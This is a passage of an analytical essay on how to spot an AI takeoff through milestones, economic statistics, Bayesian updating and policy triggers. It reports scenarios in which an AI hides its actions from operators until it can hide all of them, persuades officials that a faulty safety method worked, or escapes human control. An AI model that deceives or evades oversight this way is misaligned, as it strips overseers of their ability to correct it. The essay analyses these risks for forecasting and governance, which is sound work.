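The last of these addresses a weakness that many of the researchers recognised. Fifteen of them distinguished having good ideas from carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones, since producing many ideas is easy. A test of judgement, like the one in which AI predicted which of two research ideas would do better, would therefore be more informative than another coding test.

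One milestone was companies using many of their most advanced systems only internally, which a forecasting researcher said he would take as a sign of a fast takeoff. Of the 20 participants with a clear view on whether companies would release models that could speed up AI research, half expected companies to keep them internal, and only a fifth expected a public release. Participants said that keeping the models internal would give a company an advantage over competitors and let it use scarce chips for research instead of serving customers. If companies do this, outsiders will find it harder to check the other milestones just as AI systems begin to reach them.

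The same forecaster said of exact thresholds that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger it stands for. It is easy to check whether a system can write ten thousand lines of correct code, but a system could do that without being able to choose a research project. A tenfold gain in researchers' productivity is much closer to what matters, but a company would have to measure it and be willing to publish the result.

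## Using milestones to monitor progress

Whether a milestone comes early enough depends on what the warning is for. A government that wants to help displaced workers can wait for the first job losses, provided it has the money and programmes ready. But it may have to act while growth and employment still look normal if it fears losing control of AI systems.

### Could AI become decisive before growth changes?

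In his December 2020 essay *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo argues that output figures could easily come too late to prevent a loss of control. He is concerned with the point of no return, after which people have lost most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. Some AI abilities would bring about that point after a delay, and some abilities, perhaps different ones, would speed up world output after another delay. Unless the abilities and the delays both happen to match, either event could come years before the other.

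Growth might come second partly because new abilities tend to appear first in systems that are very expensive to run. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, a human-level AI costs $10,000 per hour of thought. No firm would use it to replace a lawyer who charges $400 an hour, so output would hardly change. But a government or a political faction could afford $240,000 a day for an exceptionally good strategist.

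Growth may also take longer than a seizure of power. To speed up the world economy, companies have to design products, build factories and displace established competitors, whereas Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. If an AI system's developers had used a faulty safety method, the system might not have to conquer anything, only persuade officials that the method had worked, which many respected people would already be telling them. Kokotajlo also describes a cold war in which the great powers hoard their best AI instead of selling it, and a world in which AI-written persuasion damages public debate so badly that people can't agree on safeguards.

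Kokotajlo's historical precedent is colonialism. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world output did not clearly accelerate until around 1850. When the essay appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum as *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, a reader objected that growth was already picking up by 1700, since population growth had roughly doubled by then. Kokotajlo agreed that the GDP of the most advanced countries would be a better measure than world output, but thought most of his points still held. A single precedent shows only that such dominance can come before growth clearly accelerates.

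In his exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky goes further and says that world output tends to stay on its trend because many separate obstacles hold it there. For instance, perfect machine translation would not double world trade, because language is only one barrier to trade. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”* raises the similar possibility that governments keep very capable AI tools from changing housing or medicine and few people get rich from them.

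Yudkowsky also denies that a feedback loop must give visible warning before it takes off. He compares it to a nuclear reactor, where if each neutron produces 0.999 new ones on average, a burst of neutrons shrinks about 22,000-fold over 10,000 generations. At 1.001, the burst grows about 22,000-fold, even though the reactor's design has barely changed. He doesn't expect small rebellions by AI systems to precede a large one either, because a system that could hide only 95% of its actions from its operators would have good reason to behave until it could hide all of them.

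Christiano replies that there would be financial signs of the approach. If a company can raise enough money to train an AI system that could take over the world, somebody could probably have raised half as much six months earlier to train one that would only transform the world, and then made enormous profits. He also expects the delay between inventing AI systems and using them widely to shrink as the systems improve. There should then be a period when AI is powerful enough to change the economy and quick enough to install, but not yet able to take over the world. Yudkowsky grants that an early system might make a lot of money for a few months, but doubts that this would show up in world output.

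Another objection to Kokotajlo is that AI can be useful in many more ways than it can be catastrophic, so growth should speed up somewhat before a point of no return. He answers that faster growth might require automating something like 30% of human tasks, and that a system able to do that might also be able to cause a point of no return. The weak-link model strengthens his answer, since in that model AI could take over a great many tasks while growth stayed at ordinary rates.

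The three views differ less about the first signs than about what follows them:

| View | First | Next | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's slow takeoff | AI revenue and investment climb steeply | World output doubles within four years | AI far more capable than people; output doubles in one year |
| Kokotajlo's mixed scenario | Profitable AI products, accidents and public alarm | People lose control while growth is still about 3% | Growth jumps to 300% without stopping at 30% |
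| Yudkowsky's sudden takeoff | Impressive demonstrations; some profits where regulation is light | A research project passes a threshold | Catastrophe, with growth still on trend |

The evidence so far fits the first column, so it does little to settle the dispute. Kokotajlo considers the market value of leading AI projects a much better measure than world output, and by that standard there are already some signs of a takeoff. According to Arab News' *A world of abundance?* (2025), AI and technology companies accounted for about three-quarters of the gains in the S&P 500 that year. But investors were also enthusiastic during the dot-com boom, and no takeoff followed.

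Even Christiano, the best-known defender of the gradual view, gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. In a fast takeoff, the four-year doubling wouldn't come first, so output growth is not a reliable warning for people who worry about losing control of AI.

### How late the figures arrive

Even if the economy changes first, statisticians need time to measure the change. The table shows when American agencies normally publish the first figures for a period that begins on 1 January. The last column shows how much an AI ability that doubles every four months would grow between that date and publication.

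| Series | First figure | Later revisions | Growth of the ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year real interest rate | The same day | None | None |
| Employment in January | Early February | In the next two months, then yearly | 1.2-fold |
| Electricity generation in January | Late March | Over the following year | 1.6-fold |
| GDP, January to March | Late April | In the next two months, then each September | 2-fold |
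| Total factor productivity for the year | The following spring | As GDP changes | 13-fold |
| Yearly input-output tables | September of the following year | Yearly | About 35-fold |

Several recent estimates put the doubling time of METR's time horizon at about four months. O'Neill and colleagues estimated about seven months from data up to 2025, and at that rate the time horizon would grow more than fourfold before the first productivity figure came out. A longer time horizon doesn't bring a proportional gain in economic usefulness, but the models in use when a yearly figure appears will be much better than those in use during the year it describes.

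The Stanford lab uses data from input-output tables to calculate its network-adjusted capital shares, which are among the best measures of whether machines are making machines. In July 2026, the newest yearly tables covered 2024, so the flat reading for electronics probably reflects conditions in 2024 at the latest, before the jump in robot output. The most detailed tables take much longer to publish, and those for 2017 came out in 2023.

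Initial figures can also be wrong by more than the effect analysts are looking for. In August 2024, the Bureau of Labor Statistics provisionally cut its March 2024 job count by 818,000, and six months later it settled on a cut of about 600,000. That is only around 0.4% of all jobs, but a loss of 600,000 jobs to AI would be major news.

Noise in the data delays the detection of moderate changes in growth longer than publication lags do. Suppose annual output growth normally varies by about two percentage points around its average. If the average rises from 2% to 4%, a single year of 4% growth is not unusual, and analysts would need roughly four years of data to be fairly confident that something had changed. An ability that doubles every four months would double twelve times in that period. People would notice a jump to 10% growth within two or three quarters, but the mild acceleration that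 might precede such an explosion would take much longer to detect from output statistics.

### How much one crossing should change a belief

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a takeoff is under way, and the world then reaches a milestone that is four times as likely with a takeoff as without one. Out of 1,000 possible worlds, 100 would have a takeoff under way. The milestone is reached in 80 of those 100 worlds and in 180 of the other 900. That makes 260 worlds that reach the milestone, and 80 of them, or 31%, have a takeoff.

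The general rule is

odds afterwards = odds before × likelihood ratio

The odds here start at 1 to 9, and multiplying them by the likelihood ratio of 4 gives 4 to 9, which is again 31%. So an impressive milestone can triple someone's estimate of the probability of a takeoff and still leave a takeoff less likely than not.

The same reasoning applies when a sign fails to appear. In this example it is missing from 740 worlds, only 20 of which have a takeoff, so the estimate should fall below 3%. Now suppose that half of all takeoffs would be preceded by visibly fast output growth, and that such growth would occur in only 2% of cases without a takeoff. Seeing it should raise the estimate from 10% to 74%, but not seeing it should lower the estimate only to about 5%, so ordinary growth gives sceptics only weak evidence against a takeoff.

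Nobody can measure these likelihoods, because no takeoff has ever happened. The best substitute is for people on both sides to record their probabilities before a milestone is reached. In 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano did this for whether AI would achieve a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky put the chance at 16% or more, and Christiano at first put it below 4%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025.

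That is a likelihood ratio of about four, so someone who had given Yudkowsky's view of AI progress a 10% chance should have raised it to about 31%. But the result is evidence mainly about how suddenly AI improves at mathematics, and much less about the order of economic events. Christiano had said that a gold medal could come well before a large economic impact.

Two signs should each count in full only if they provide separate information. Two independent signs, each with a likelihood ratio of four, would raise the estimate from 10% to 64%, and three would raise it to 88%. But suppose the signs are a rise in data centre construction and a rise in electricity generation. Anyone who knows about the construction should already expect generation to rise. If, given the construction, generation rises in 90% of worlds with a takeoff and 60% of those without, its ratio is only 1.5, and it raises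 the estimate from 31% after the first sign to 40%.

Much of the evidence for a singularity overlaps. A better model raises benchmark scores, time horizons and company ratings of automated research together, and forecasters who see those numbers move their predicted dates earlier. Counting each of these changes as separate confirmation is probably the easiest way to become overconfident.

### Five areas to watch

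*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), an April report from the research organisation RAND, proposes a set of indicators for governments. Each indicator relates to a question on which forecasters disagree. Three language models did most of the drafting, and the researchers directed, checked and revised it.

| Area | What to watch | Question it bears on |
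|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Scores on problems unlike the training data | Can current methods produce real reasoning? |
| Automation of AI research | Share of research tasks that AI largely does; its part in new research directions | Will AI speed up its own development? |
| Economic usefulness | Productivity of different workers; adoption beyond pilot projects | How fast do abilities change the economy? |
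| Investment in computing | Cost of training runs, and whether larger ones still pay off | Do returns to scale diminish? |
| Sensitive capabilities | Tests of cyber, biological and autonomous operations | Can AI carry out dangerous tasks as well as describe them? |

This is a sensible list, and its areas overlap less than those in many collections of benchmarks, but such a list quickly goes out of date. The table in the RAND report puts AI well below expert level on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2 and on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems. According to another chapter, however, a Google model scored roughly 85% on ARC-AGI-2 in February 2026. By October, an OpenAI model was writing papers on open research problems.

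Sarma and colleagues also find it significant that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates, and they call these methods independent. Elsewhere they warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same mistakes. The warning seems right, so the agreement between methods deserves less weight than they give it.

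### Should crossing a line trigger a response?

Sarma and colleagues want their indicators to give officials a shared vocabulary and a structure for regular assessments, and they advise against using them to trigger responses automatically. It is hard to choose a threshold in advance, experts dispute its significance when a system reaches it, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee. AI systems have already passed professional exams and beaten benchmarks that people had designed to last for years, and no single success changed policy very much.

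Milestones can still serve as triggers for reconsidering a plan. Governments should revise plans that assume slow progress if AI systems can complete software projects of several weeks on their own, or if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. People could dispute whether either trigger has been met. Agents have completed what looked like months of software work, but a researcher had to remind them to keep going. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research in August, and AI was at least a collaborator in over 90% of it. Whether that meets the second trigger depends on what "substantially" means.

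The best argument for deciding on responses before a milestone is reached is that the dispute will be worse afterwards. By then, the system's developer will have spent billions on it and will have a strong incentive to argue that the milestone was badly chosen. Deliberation also takes time. If a legislature needs eighteen months to pass a law, an ability that doubles every four months will grow about 23-fold in the meantime.

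Leading AI companies have already accepted part of this argument. Their safety frameworks tie stricter precautions to specific dangerous abilities, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous before anybody sells it. For the same reason, Sarma and colleagues want security measures to follow demonstrated abilities, and they want governments to assume the shorter of the plausible timelines. They think policies for displaced workers can wait until economic effects are visible, but governments must build the means to respond beforehand, because expanding unemployment insurance or retraining takes years of legislation and administration.

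American unemployment insurance shows that automatic responses can work. When unemployment in a state passes set levels, people who have used up their ordinary benefits can get extra weeks without a new vote in Congress. This works partly because a mistake does little harm. If unemployment soon falls again, the extra benefits stop.

That suggests a way to choose responses in advance. A response is worthwhile if the probability of a takeoff, multiplied by the loss it would prevent, exceeds its cost. If extra audits of AI companies would cost $1 billion and prevent $20 billion of damage if a takeoff were under way, they are worthwhile at any probability above 5%. A halt to all large training runs that would cost $300 billion and prevent $500 billion of damage is worthwhile only above 60%. At the 31% in the earlier example, the government should begin the audits but not the halt.

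This calculation fails if the possible loss is human extinction, because almost any precaution then looks worthwhile. Sarma and colleagues make a similar point about arguments from catastrophic risk. They note that too much caution also does harm, by creating rules that protect large companies from smaller rivals and by keeping some research from ever starting, and that people tend to overlook this harm because it is so spread out.

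A reasonable compromise would automatically trigger cheap, reversible steps such as audits, reports to regulators and tighter security. For expensive steps, a law could specify who must decide and within how many days, but leave the decision itself open. Naming a decision-maker and a deadline matters because a promise merely to "reassess" is easy to put off.

### Who does the measuring

Any such rule needs figures that the companies can't easily manipulate. The most informative figures, such as AI's share of research work, currently come from the companies themselves, and even outside benchmarks have not always been independent. Sarma and colleagues recount that OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems learned of this only when OpenAI announced its model o3's score. The version of Llama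 4 Maverick that Meta submitted to a public ranking was specially tuned and differed substantially from the one it released. Neither case proves that the scores were false, but both show why testers should be independent of the companies they test.

Tests also become less useful over time. The MMLU benchmark, which covers 57 academic subjects, was meant to be difficult when it was released in 2020. GPT-3 scored about 43% and human experts about 90%. Three years later, GPT-4 scored 86.4%, and the best models since then have scored too close together for the test to distinguish them. Researchers also found that GPT-4 could guess a missing answer option in MMLU questions 57% of the time, which suggests that some of the questions may have been in its training data.

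Publishing a milestone can change the progress it measures. Moore's law began as an observation about computer chips, but chip-makers then used it to plan their research, and Gordon Moore called it more or less self-fulfilling. If AI companies compete on METR's time horizon, they will train their models on long software tasks, and the horizon will rise faster than the models' ability to do other work. A fixed threshold with legal consequences would instead give companies a reason to understate their progress. For example, a company that wanted to avoid an audit at 50% automation could classify more of its research as human-led.

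### Better data

Sarma and colleagues recommend replacing test questions regularly, in some cases every month, and keeping some of them secret from developers. They would have organisations outside the AI companies do this work, with continuous funding. Even an excellent benchmark would soon stop being useful, as the others have.

They also want forecasting contests on milestones six to twenty-four months away, to find out whose predictions deserve trust. In a contest that the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, for example, professional forecasters with excellent general records underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks by the widest margin. They still did so in the second year, when machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved. But skill at predicting next year's test scores may not carry over to predicting a singularity.

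Writing in Arab News, the economist Diane Coyle calls GDP a lagging indicator at best, since steam and electricity took decades to appear in it. She also complains that official statistics lack basic facts, such as which firms use AI agents and for what. With John Poquiz, she proposes tracking energy consumption, labour market shifts, data use and the adoption of AI agents. She would add surveys of how people spend their time and measures of how industries and firms are reorganising.

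Time-use surveys seem especially promising because they could detect changes that GDP misses, such as the hours people save by using a free chatbot instead of visiting a lawyer. At work, the surveys could show people moving from doing tasks to supervising machines. However, the American Time Use Survey normally publishes its results only once a year, about six months after the year ends, so a smaller monthly survey might be more useful. Coyle also warns that many statistical agencies, especially in the United States, are in disarray, which makes new surveys harder to start.

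Some official monitoring is under way. Besides the Census Bureau's survey and the indicators that Federal Reserve staff proposed, the US government's AI Action Plan set up an AI Workforce Research Hub to produce recurring analyses and prepare for different levels of impact. None of these would provide information about what is happening inside an AI company.

Sarma and colleagues want companies to record the same things in the same format, including how many experiments AI agents run, how long the experiments last, how often they fail and what share of the code AI writes. A single company has little reason to go first, since its figures could help competitors or attract regulators. Sarma and colleagues therefore suggest that companies agree on the format now, even if the data stay private for now, so that regulators could get the data quickly if governments later required it.

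How often companies report would matter too. An ability that doubles every four months would grow eightfold between yearly reports, but by about 19% between monthly ones.
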